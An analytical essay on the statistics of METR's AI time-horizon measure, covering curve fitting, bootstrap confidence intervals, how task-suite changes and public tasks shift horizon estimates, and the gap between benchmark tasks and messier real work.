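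The factor of 26 between Moss's typical and marginal horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also hard to explain. Moss attributed it to spread in difficulty alone, but that spread can account for a factor of at most about 3.7. Its effect is largest when a model always passes tasks below a certain difficulty and always fails tasks above it. To pass 80% of tasks, such a model needs tasks short enough that their mean difficulty is 0.84 standard deviations below that level, assuming difficulty follows a bell curve. One standard deviation is equivalent to a factor of 4.7 in task length, so the tasks must be 4.7^0.84, or about 3.7, times shorter. Shallower slopes reduce the factor further. Most of the gap must therefore come from elsewhere in the fit, perhaps from the slopes, which Moss allowed to differ from task to task.

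Barry had built a similar item-response model and agreed that the marginal horizon was the right one to report. For recent AI models, its 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that the two fits disagreed because Moss had included tasks whose human times were only researchers' estimates. An error in an estimated time looks like unusual difficulty, so it inflates the spread in difficulty among tasks of the same length. Moss had treated all human times as exact and expected the gap to shrink in a fit that allowed for errors in them.

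Like Barry's fit, most of the alternative curves in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lengthened the 80% horizons of recent AI models. One local curve is an especially direct check on the standard curve, because it uses no logistic formula and no assumption about difficulty. It gives Claude Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes before any correction for noisy human times, compared with 70 minutes from the standard curve. If the standard method overstated 80% horizons tenfold, Opus 4.6 would have failed far more of the tasks between 7 and 70 minutes than it did.

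METR's standard 80% horizons are therefore more likely to be too short than too long. Even if Moss were right, the doubling time would hardly change, because the correction divides every AI model's 80% horizon by about the same number.

### What a falling curve can reveal about failure during a task

Differences in difficulty also make it harder to use horizons to work out when during a task AI models fail. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the risk of failure is constant over the course of a task. If so, an AI model that gets through one stretch of work with 80% probability gets through three stretches of the same length with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. The 80% horizon should thus be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322), and the 99% horizon about one seventieth.

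Ord thought the risk of failure would be constant if a task were a long chain of steps and failing any one of them meant failing the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough to the constant-risk prediction given the noise. People did not fit that prediction. They succeeded at about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half and more than a fifth of those lasting twelve hours, where a constant risk would give a success rate below 1%. Ord suggested that people might be better at recovering from mistakes, but also noted that the figures mixed people of different abilities. Ord added in a footnote that mixing easy and hard tasks could make an AI model's risk seem to decline even if it was constant within every task.

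Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dropped the assumption that the risk of failure stays constant during a task, because the Weibull curves that Hamilton (2026) fitted had a shape parameter below 1 for every AI model. A value below 1 means that the risk falls as the task goes on. A more flexible curve will always fit better, but its shape parameter need not be below 1 for every model. It remained puzzling that Claude Opus 4.5 had a shape parameter similar to those of other models, because its long 50% horizon and unremarkable 80% horizon should have meant an unusually low one.

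The revision rested on the Weibull curve, which the data did not favour over METR's logistic curve. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fitted better for seven AI models and the logistic curve for another seven. The two curves agree closely between 20% and 80% success but diverge outside that range. According to Ord, the Weibull curve implies a 99% horizon a twentieth as long as the logistic one. Hamilton estimated that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates would require more than 10,000 tasks.

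More tasks would not settle how risk changes within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks would still look like declining risk. A proof that Zhao published in November 2026 shows that if each task's risk follows a Weibull pattern with shape k, and tasks differ in their overall risk, a logistic curve with slope β can arise from any k of at least β. With a slope of 0.6, k could be 0.7 (declining risk), 1 (constant risk) or 3 (steeply rising risk), and the curve would be the same. For the same reason, Hamilton's estimates give only a minimum for k. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant risk and varied difficulty, a Weibull fit returned a shape of 0.53, lower than nearly all of the values that had persuaded Ord.

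Zhao's test uses repeated runs because they show how much tasks of the same length differ. If all one-hour tasks were equally likely to be failed, the chance of succeeding twice would be the square of the chance of succeeding once, whereas the two chances would be equal if each task were either always passed or always failed. In Zhao's statistical model, two runs of a task both succeed as often as a single run succeeds on tasks 2^(1/k) times as long. That factor is 2 when the risk of failure stays constant during a task, more than 2 when it declines and less than 2 when it rises.

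For Claude Opus 4.6, Zhao's estimates imply a factor of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 1.9, which suggests a rising risk. But runs launched together might agree for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a shared technical fault. Using only pairs of runs from different batches extends the interval to just over 2, so it no longer excludes a constant risk, which corresponds to a factor of 2. When Zhao kept only the tasks that baseliners had timed, the interval included 2 for all ten of the leading AI models on TH1.1. The evidence for rising risk is therefore fragile. There was no evidence of declining risk, since none of the intervals lay wholly above 2 across more than 600 combinations of AI model and analysis method.

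## Confidence intervals for one AI model's horizon

Choosing a different reasonable curve changes Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5. Using a different set of tasks could change it considerably more, and METR's published confidence intervals estimate how much.

### Redrawing the suite

METR calculates these intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. A bootstrap treats the existing suite as a stand-in for the much larger collection of tasks that METR might have written, and imitates writing a new suite by drawing at random from the old one. It is hierarchical because it draws groups of tasks before it draws the tasks in them. For TH1.1, which has 79 task families, one round works as follows:

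1. The software draws 79 families at random from the 79, putting each one back before the next draw. Some families come up two or three times, and on average about 29 don't come up at all.
2. Within each drawn family, it draws tasks in the same way.
3. For each drawn task, it draws from the AI model's runs, again putting each one back.
4. It recomputes the weights, fits the logistic curve and records the horizon.

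Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times. When the 10,000 horizons are sorted from shortest to longest, the 95% interval runs from roughly the 250th to the 9,750th.

The software draws families first because a model tends to pass or fail tasks in the same family together. If it drew tasks one at a time, it would treat a family of 20 similar tasks as 20 separate pieces of evidence, and the interval would be too narrow. It has to recompute the weights because they depend on family size, which a redraw can change. An early version of METR's code did not reweight the runs, and METR later tested people and AI models on fixing this bug. One of the code's maintainers fixed it in 20 minutes. A contractor took 113 minutes and produced a fix that still needed changes, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 failed on every attempt.

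The lower end of Claude Opus 4.5's first published interval was 1 hour 49 minutes. METR (2026) explained in its January note on the limits of the measure that random redraws of its tasks would give a shorter horizon than this 2.5% of the time. The interval thus shows how much the horizon might have differed if METR had tested the AI model on a new suite of similar tasks. The horizon should differ much less in a second test on the same tasks, but it could differ much more on a different kind of work, which redrawing METR's own tasks would not reveal.

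### What 25 tasks can establish

A rough calculation shows why the intervals are wide. Suppose a suite had only 25 tasks, all unrelated and all as long as the AI model's true horizon, and that the model either passes or fails each one outright. Its true success rate on such tasks is 50%. The measured rate will vary from one set of 25 to another, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of

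√(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) = 0.10

or 10 percentage points. If the measured rate comes out at 60%, the odds of success are 1.5 instead of 1. On METR's curve the odds are (h / t)^β, so the estimated horizon is too long by a factor of 1.5^(1/β). At Opus 4.6's slope of 0.6, that is a factor of about two.

Errors of one standard error are common. A 95% interval extends almost two standard errors each way, which is a factor of nearly four here. If an AI model's true horizon is 12 hours, its measured horizon could be three hours or 45.

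The slope matters as much as the number of tasks, because when success depends only weakly on length, a small change in the success rate corresponds to a large change in length. With a slope of 1, the same 10-point error would move the horizon by a factor of only 1.5. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so assuming 25 tasks near the horizon is not pessimistic for the strongest AI models.

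METR's intervals are usually narrower than this because METR also fits the curve to tasks of other lengths. If an AI model does better than expected on tasks at its 80% point, where it has an 80% chance of success, the fitted curve moves to the right and the horizon lengthens. In a logistic fit, a task with success probability p contributes information in proportion to p(1 − p). A task at the 80% point therefore contributes 64% as much as one at the 50% point, and one at the 98% point about 8%. Adding 25 tasks at the 80% point and 25 at the 20% point would reduce the typical error from a factor of two to about 1.6. The 95% interval would then extend a factor of about 2.4 each way, which is close to what METR gets for most AI models.

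This extra precision depends on the logistic curve correctly describing how success on short tasks relates to success on long ones. For example, giving Opus 4.6 perfect scores on every task under 15 minutes cut its horizon from 12 hours to nine.

It also requires tasks on both sides of the horizon. If all 50 extra tasks had been at the 80% point, they would not have made the horizon estimate any more precise. A curve with an adjustable slope can pass through both measured success rates, so the extra tasks would help to fix the slope, but the 50% point would still depend on the original 25 tasks. Opus 4.6 is close to this situation because its fitted 20% point is far beyond METR's longest task. Fitting all AI models with a common slope would make the shorter tasks useful again, provided that the models really do share one.

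### The published intervals

When METR introduced TH1.1 in January 2026, it published intervals for both suites. The table lists some of these intervals, in minutes, along with the Opus 4.6 interval that Cotra reported in March. The last two columns show how far each end of an interval is from the horizon, as a ratio.

| AI model | Suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Horizon ÷ lower end | Upper end ÷ horizon |
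|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | TH1.1 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | TH1.1 | 60 | 32 to 106 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| o3 | TH1.1 | 121 | 74 to 201 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | TH1.1 | 214 | 117 to 480 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1 | 289 | 110 to 1,268 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | TH1.1 | 320 | 170 to 729 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | 719 | about 320 to 3,960 | 2.3 | 5.5 |

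The Opus 4.6 figures in the last row are not strictly comparable with the rest, because only they date from after METR corrected its regularization mistake.

For AI models with horizons of up to about two hours, the two ends of the confidence interval are about equally far from the horizon in ratio terms. For longer horizons, the upper end starts to be proportionally much farther away. For Opus 4.6, the upper end is 66 hours, five and a half times the horizon, while the horizon is less than two and a half times the lower end of 5.3 hours.

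The cause is the lack of very long tasks. Some redraws include more of the long tasks that Opus 4.6 passed, which raises the fitted success rate at 12 hours. The slope is usually shallower too, because success falls less between the short tasks and the long ones. Both changes lengthen the horizon. If the fitted rate at 12 hours rose to 65% and the slope fell to 0.5, the horizon would be 41 hours. An equally unlucky redraw, with a rate of 35% and a slope of 0.7, would give five hours. The lucky redraw moves the horizon further from 12 hours because its slope is shallower.

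The data support the interval's lower end of five hours much better than its upper end of 66 hours. The lower end is within the range of task lengths METR tested, so it depends less on the formula. The upper end comes from extending the logistic curve to more than twice the length of the longest task tested. A curve that falls faster at long lengths, such as the Weibull, would probably put the upper end lower with the same results. Failures on tasks of 50 or 100 hours would also lower it, but METR tested none that long, and the bootstrap can only resample existing tasks.

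The change from TH1 to TH1.1, which has more than twice as many tasks of eight hours or more, shows how much long tasks affect the confidence interval. Opus 4.5's horizon rose by only 11%, but the upper end of its interval fell from 21 hours to 12. The exact ends of an interval are not very meaningful, since METR has published three versions of the TH1 interval for Opus 4.5, with upper ends of 1,225, 1,268 and 1,285 minutes.

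On most benchmarks, scores bunch together once AI models outgrow the test. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gave the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test on which the leading AI models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so scores can hardly go higher. METR's horizon estimates spread out instead. Joel Becker, a co-author of METR's original paper, told Lee that adding or removing a single task might change Opus 4.6's horizon from 14.5 hours, the estimate Becker remembered, to something like eight or 20 hours.

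### Why more runs add little

Running an AI model again is much cheaper than writing a new 20-hour task, but extra runs barely narrow the intervals. An AI model tends to get the same result every time it attempts a given task.

If each run of a task near the horizon were like a coin toss, only 3% of sets of six runs would be all passes or all failures. For GPT-5, the actual share was about two-thirds. Across all tasks and AI models it was 83%, while Fithian and Nguyen would have expected 60% if runs were independent. The expected share is as high as 60% only because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given AI model, so even independent runs would usually have the same result.

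GPT-5's pattern can be put into the 25-task example. Say that the AI model always passes a third of the tasks, always fails a third, and has an even chance on the rest. The standard error of its success rate is then:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 10.0 points |
| 25 | 6 | 8.5 points |
| 25 | 12 | 8.3 points |
| 25 | unlimited | 8.2 points |
| 50 | 6 | 6.0 points |

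Going from one run to six reduces the uncertainty somewhat. Further runs only measure more precisely how the AI model does on these 25 tasks, while most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks happened to be in the suite.

The bootstrap takes this into account. If an AI model passed a task six times out of six, redrawing its runs always gives six passes again, so redrawing runs has no effect on 83% of the sets. Nearly all the width of the interval comes from redrawing families and tasks. A bootstrap that redrew only runs would give a much narrower interval, but it would measure only how much the horizon might vary if the model attempted the same tasks again, which is much less interesting.

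METR in effect tested this when it moved its experiments from Vivaria, software it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran five AI models on the TH1 tasks with both systems. For Opus 4.5, a complete set of new runs barely changed the interval. The model's horizon was 289 minutes on Vivaria, with an interval from 104 to 1,285, and 270 minutes on Inspect, with an interval from 106 to 1,258.

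### Comparing two AI models

On TH1.1, GPT-5's interval runs from 117 to 480 minutes and Opus 4.5's from 170 to 729. This overlap doesn't show that the two horizons are roughly equal, because two 95% intervals can overlap even when the estimates, if independent, differ significantly at the 5% level. Requiring the intervals to separate completely is a much stricter test, since chance could produce such a large gap only by pushing one estimate far up and the other far down.

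If both intervals run from half the estimate to twice the estimate, they overlap until one horizon is four times as long as the other. But if the measurements are independent, a ratio of about 2.7 is already statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

METR's measurements aren't independent either, because the AI models attempt the same tasks. When one model's horizon is divided by another's, any error that the choice of tasks causes in both cancels. More of the error cancels when the models have similar strengths and weaknesses. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.7 between two AI models' success rates on the same tasks, but much of that arises because every model does better on short tasks. After they adjusted for task length, the correlation was 0.38.

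With a correlation of ρ between the errors, and intervals that extend a factor of two each way, the ratio needed for a significant difference is

2^√(2(1 − ρ))

which is 2.7 when ρ is zero and about 2.2 when it is 0.38. The 0.38 is an average over many pairs of AI models and is for success rates, not horizons, so this is only a rough guide. Two recent AI models from the same developer may well have more in common. Still, it suggests that sharing the tasks helps a little rather than a lot. METR's January note similarly described the errors in comparisons as "a bit smaller" and saw little sense in caring whether a new AI model was 10% or 20% above the previous best. Opus 4.6's horizon was about twice that of GPT-5.2, which came out two months earlier. By this reckoning, even a doubling falls just short of significance. Lee was confident that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier AI models, but thought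 it hard to say by how much.

A paired comparison uses the shared tasks more directly, by subtracting one AI model's success rate from the other's on each task and averaging the differences. The test is whether that average is large relative to how much the differences vary from task to task. A task that both AI models always fail contributes a difference of zero, however hard it is, so the difficulty of the suite has little effect on the result.

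METR used this method to compare Vivaria with Inspect. GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes on Vivaria (interval 4.2 to 18.1) and 6.0 minutes on Inspect (2.8 to 12.4). o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes on Vivaria and 78 on Inspect. Each model's two intervals overlapped almost entirely, but paired tests showed that both models scored significantly higher on Vivaria. METR took this as reasonable evidence that the models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including the wording of the prompts.

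Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon changed by more than o3's, from 122 minutes on Vivaria to 164 on Inspect, but the paired test found no significant difference. The size of a change in horizon therefore seems to be a poor guide to the strength of the evidence for a real difference. Conditions were favourable for a paired test, though, because each AI model was compared with itself. Two different AI models' results will differ on more tasks, which makes the paired differences more variable and a real gap harder to detect.

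A paired test of success rates shows which AI model passes more tasks, but not how many times longer its horizon is. To estimate that ratio, one could redraw the suite once, fit both AI models' curves to the same redrawn tasks, record the ratio of their horizons, and repeat. The middle 95% of the recorded ratios would be a 95% interval for that ratio. Nobody can reconstruct this interval from METR's published ones, because METR's software redraws the tasks separately for each AI model. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry describes a new version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The new version similarly allows direct comparisons between AI models.

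### Too wide or too narrow?

The upper end of the TH1 interval for Opus 4.5 was more than 11 times the lower end, and some readers complained that such an imprecise measure was useless for discussing AI progress. They were right that the interval was too wide to tell whether Opus 4.5's horizon was three hours or ten. But the width is misleading when comparing AI models, because part of the error is common to all of them.

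The intervals are also too wide as a guide to how much a horizon should change when METR revises its suite. They allow for an entirely new set of tasks, but 155 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 came from TH1, some of them with changes. METR pointed out this overlap when its new doubling time fell within the old interval. Most of the new horizons also fell within their old intervals, but this was not a demanding test because of the overlap.

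Others think the intervals are too narrow, because they leave several errors out:

- METR treats the human times as exact.
- Every redraw uses the same logistic formula, so an error in the curve's shape never shows up.
- A different scaffold, or more work on adapting it, might get better results from the same AI model. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks on this for each of two AI models and made at most minor changes for the rest.
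- If reviewers miss a run in which the AI model cheated, it stays a pass in every redraw.
- The suite may differ from the work that people care about.

Fithian and Nguyen's curves provide the clearest evidence that these omissions matter. They moved some horizons of 2 to 15 minutes outside METR's intervals, even though the suite had plenty of tasks of that length.

Most of the omitted errors would widen the intervals by less than their full size, because independent errors partly offset each other. Statisticians combine them by adding the squares of their logarithms. The lower end of Opus 4.6's interval is a factor of 2.3 below its horizon, and adding an independent error of a factor of 1.5 would increase that factor only to about 2.5. This fits with ErnestScribbler's finding that uncertainty in human times adds just 14% to the width.

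That calculation understates the effect of errors that mostly go in one direction. Most alternative curves shorten Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, so they are a reason to lower the estimate rather than to widen the interval on both sides. A large systematic error can also still matter. ErnestScribbler also calculated that if all the human times were off in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3, which is about the gap between Opus 4.6's estimate and the lower end of its interval.

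## How the choice of tasks changes the estimates

Only 14 of the 170 tasks in METR's original suite took a person between one and four hours, although most of the leading AI models of 2025 had horizons in that range. Another 14 took eight hours or more. TH1.1 raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours to 31, but most of their human times were estimated rather than measured, and none was longer than 30 hours. The bootstrap shows how much a horizon might change with other tasks of the same kind. Comparing the estimates from before and after METR changed the suite tests the effect of task choice more directly.

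### Fourteen tasks between one and four hours

*How to game the METR plot* mainly criticizes the shortage of tasks in this range. When METR published its first results in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at 59 minutes. Yet it succeeded in about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, which suggests a longer horizon. The estimate was lower because the model failed every attempt at the six tasks of two to four hours, and the logistic curve had to fit those failures too.

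According to the post, most of the six were "capture the flag" contests, in which the contestant breaks into a computer system to find a hidden piece of text. The post's author suspected that Anthropic had held back from training Claude in cybersecurity because the skills are dangerous. If so, the 59 minutes partly reflected Anthropic's safety policy.

Chance could also explain the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about 15 minutes, so its curve had a slope close to 1 and predicted 26% success on tasks of nearly three hours. At that rate, a model that either passes or fails each task outright would fail all six about one time in six if the tasks were unrelated, and more often if they resembled one another. For tasks of one to two hours, the curve predicts about 41%, but there were only eight of them, which gives a standard error of around 17 percentage points, so the observed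 60% is not very surprising either. These results are therefore weak evidence against the curve, but they support the post's wider complaint that people were drawing large conclusions about AI progress from very few tasks.

A second complaint was that the HCAST tasks of about one to four hours were mostly cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering, and that METR had published short descriptions of them. A developer could train an AI model on similar problems, and passing just one or two more tasks would noticeably lengthen the model's horizon. The post did not accuse any company of doing this to improve its place on METR's chart, but companies have commercial reasons to train for the same skills, and OpenAI had openly done so with its Codex models. Such training, whatever the motive, would make horizons grow faster on METR's tasks than on work that developers do not train for.

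The post's author also argued that the logistic formula almost guaranteed an exponential trend. The author used only each AI model's overall success rate, not which tasks it had passed, assumed a slope of 0.7 for every model, and still got steady doubling. In the comments, a METR employee fitted a cruder curve and also got exponential growth. The employee attributed this to METR's tasks being spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of human time while AI models' overall scores rise at a roughly constant rate. Another reader, who estimated success only from tasks near each length, found a similar trend with somewhat wider intervals. The post's author then leaned towards thinking the formula did not matter, and saw the choice of topics as the greater risk.

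The employee's explanation can be checked with arithmetic. There are nearly 17 doublings between one second and 30 hours, so if the tasks are spread evenly across them, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 6% of the tasks. One commenter gave overall scores of 66% for o3 and 75% for Claude Opus 4.5. That nine-point gap should correspond to about 1.5 doublings, and their TH1 horizons, 94 and 289 minutes, are 1.6 doublings apart.

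Six percent of 170 tasks is about ten tasks per doubling of task length. Between one and four hours there were only seven per doubling, so an AI model could double its horizon in that range by passing fewer additional tasks, and luck on a single task had a larger effect on the estimate.

The horizon is still more than a relabelled test score, because it comes from a fit of success against human time. If METR doubled the number of two-hour tasks, every AI model's overall score would change, but its horizon would on average stay the same. The fit depends on longer tasks being harder, which the post doubted for tasks above one minute. A reader checked this by removing the SWAA tasks, which take only a few seconds. Average success then fell by 7.6 percentage points for each doubling of human time, close to the 7.2 points with SWAA included, but human time explained only about half of the variation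 between tasks, down from 83%. One of the people who built SWAA replied that narrowing the range of task lengths always has this effect; in a suite made up entirely of 47-minute tasks, for example, human time would explain none of the variation.

### From TH1 to TH1.1

More tasks of the same kind would reduce the noise in a horizon without moving it in any particular direction, but tasks of a different kind can move it. The change from TH1 to TH1.1 did some of both. METR removed 15 tasks, revised another 53 and added 73 HCAST tasks that had passed its quality checks too late for the original paper. The revisions changed the task itself in 27 cases, the human time in 13, and both in 13. Most of the tasks METR removed or revised had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or an easy way to cheat. Only 102 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 are unchanged from TH1.

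METR remeasured 14 of its 33 AI models. The table gives the 50% horizons, in minutes, for some of them. The TH1 figures differ slightly from those METR first published.

| AI model | TH1 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
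| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Both the horizons and the relative gaps between AI models changed from TH1 to TH1.1. The later version of GPT-4 had a horizon more than 1.5 times as long as the earlier version's on TH1, but the two are nearly equal on TH1.1. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on TH1 and 1.5 times on TH1.1. A suite can therefore favour one AI model over another even though both attempt the same tasks.

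The trend became steeper because the older horizons fell and the newer ones rose. Over the 32 months from the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.7 times on TH1 and 6.5 times on TH1.1. METR's doubling time for AI models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and for those released since 2024 from 109 to 89. A small part of these drops may be due to which AI models METR left out, since the two trend lines don't use quite the same ones. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had no new measurements of GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and reused their TH1 horizons.

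METR thought that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which was natural because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. Difficulty may increase more slowly with human time in TH1.1 than in TH1, making short tasks harder for their length and long ones easier. That would explain why horizons fell for weak AI models and rose for strong ones. The two GPT-4 versions also have horizons in the range where Fithian and Nguyen found that difficulty barely depends on task length, so a few extra failures could have shortened those horizons a lot.

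METR had switched its test software from Vivaria to Inspect at the same time, which could have caused some of the changes. To separate the two effects, it ran three AI models on both suites with both systems. These are their 50% horizons in minutes:

| AI model | TH1, Vivaria | TH1, Inspect | TH1.1, Vivaria | TH1.1, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
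| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

METR attributed most of the changes to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and a relatively small share to the software. The results for o3 fit this, since the new tasks lengthened its horizon from 94 to 116 minutes on the old software, Vivaria, and moving to the new software, Inspect, then added only three minutes. GPT-4o is a less clear case, because the new software alone and the new tasks alone each shortened its horizon by about a third.

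The fall in the first GPT-4's horizon can't be due to Inspect, since METR ran that model on the new tasks in Vivaria. When METR changed only the software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by a third, though its task scores did not differ significantly. That comparison did not include GPT-5, which had the largest rise, so some of its 55% increase may not be due to the new tasks.

### Public tasks and Claude Opus 4.6

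Developers can read 34 of the tasks in TH1.1: 28 from HCAST, all five that remain from RE-Bench, and one from SWAA. The published versions come with solutions and a request not to train AI models on them. In March 2026 METR refitted its curves without these tasks to see whether they had inflated the results. Most AI models' 50% horizons rose or fell by no more than 5 to 10%. Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

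Nearly all of the difference came from RE-Bench. On four of its tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. The gains add up to slightly less than three extra tasks passed. But these are eight-hour tasks, near the long end of the suite, where each result has a large effect on the fitted curve.

METR considered the scores legitimate. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on the published tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The goal in RE-Bench tasks is to get the best possible score on some measure, and Opus 4.6 was also strong on similar optimisation problems in Anthropic's own tests. METR therefore took the 40% as an illustration of how much a few tasks can matter.

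Both horizons are reasonable estimates. The shorter one isn't a correction of the longer one, because removing the public tasks removes every RE-Bench task, and with them much of the evidence of a skill that Opus 4.6 seems to really have. But the two estimates imply very different rates of progress. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours. Going from five hours to 12 in that time means doubling every two months, while going to about seven means doubling every five months.

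In January 2026 Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March, the longer figure had already made that forecast seem much too conservative to Cotra.

### Why 16 hours was the limit

Most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged, and AI models were improving faster than METR could add longer tasks. On May 8, METR published a horizon for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

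Beyond that point, even a doubling of the horizon hardly shows in the results. Suppose two AI models have horizons of 16 and 32 hours, and both have Opus 4.6's slope of 0.6. If a typical task among the 31 longest takes 15 hours, the curve predicts that the first model will pass 51% of them and the second 61%, a difference of about three tasks. The standard error of a success rate measured on 31 tasks is nine percentage points, so the stronger model could easily score no better than the weaker one.

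Much longer tasks would separate them, but these are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimated that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. That is more hours than all the human timings in METR's original paper combined. Even these estimates may be too low, because about half of METR's earlier human attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench failed, producing no usable time.

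### The harder tasks of November 2026

In November METR added some tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than those in the earlier suites, and others that were more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, exponential progress continued on tasks whose results can be checked automatically, but AI models did worse on tasks that required judgment. In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers found none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

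This contrast supports the concern about topics in *How to game the METR plot*. Developers improve AI models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. The method works best when a program can check the answer. METR also needed automatic checking to score hundreds of runs, so its earlier suites consisted of the kind of work that is easiest to train for. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that AI models fell short on open-ended tasks.

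The harder tasks make long horizons measurable but make their growth rate more difficult to estimate. Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks, while the 12 hours for Opus 4.6 came from TH1.1. Comparing the two directly would count any difference between the suites as AI progress. If the new tasks lengthened horizons by 55%, as the change to TH1.1 did for GPT-5, that alone would look like 0.6 of a doubling, or a little over two months of progress at the November pace. Measuring the same AI models on both suites would show the size of the shift. If those models covered a wide range of ability, it could also show whether newer models gain more from the change than older ones, as they did in January.

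### Work that the suites leave out

A bootstrap cannot warn of differences like these, because it never draws a task family that METR didn't write.

Most paid work is less tidy than METR's tasks. It often involves other people, and no program can score the result. METR's original paper found that AI models did worse on tasks that were messier in these ways. In later work, METR found that models also scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests did.

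The shallow slopes of METR's curves turn a moderate drop in success into a large drop in the horizon. Suppose that messier work divides the odds of success by k at every task length. The new 50% horizon is then

h / k^(1/β)

where h is the old horizon and β the slope. If k is 3, tasks that an AI model used to pass 75% of the time become even chances. With Opus 4.6's slope of 0.6, its horizon would be about six times shorter, falling from 12 hours to just under two. That is far below the lower end of its 95% interval, 5.3 hours, even though nothing about METR's measurement was wrong.

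METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. For example, horizons for operating a computer by sight were earlier found to be 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. If the slope is the same, a horizon 40 times shorter requires the odds of success to fall by a factor k of only about 9, which would turn 90% success into 50%.

A spread like this may not be visible within METR's own tasks. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used those tasks to look for signs that AI models are much better at some kinds of work than others, but did not find the strong contrast its author expected. One explanation the author gave was that the suite covers too narrow a range of work, and that the contrast might be much clearer outside it.

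Comparisons with outside data are informative, but they rarely isolate the effect of the tasks, because the way of measuring changes too. *WeirdML Time Horizons* calculated horizons from a separate set of machine-learning problems and also found that a single trend fitted well, from June 2023 to February 2026. But its human times were a language model's estimates of how long a median AI researcher would take without AI help. METR timed contractors, and let those attempting RE-Bench use language models. Such help shortens human times and therefore horizons, so the two sets of horizons can have similar trends without being comparable in hours.

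*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found a larger gap between METR-style 80% horizons and data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributed the gap to real work being far messier than benchmarks. The ratios are rough because Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of using METR's measurements.

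If messier work shortened every AI model's horizon by the same factor, the doubling time would not change, and forecasters could correct for the difference by moving their dates later by a fixed amount. A sixfold reduction would delay the dates by 2.6 doublings, or about nine months at the November pace. METR found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, but according to Naam, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Four months at one company is too short to establish a different doubling time. If the slower growth continued, though, the delay would get longer with every doubling, and a fixed correction would not be enough.

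## Errors in the human completion times

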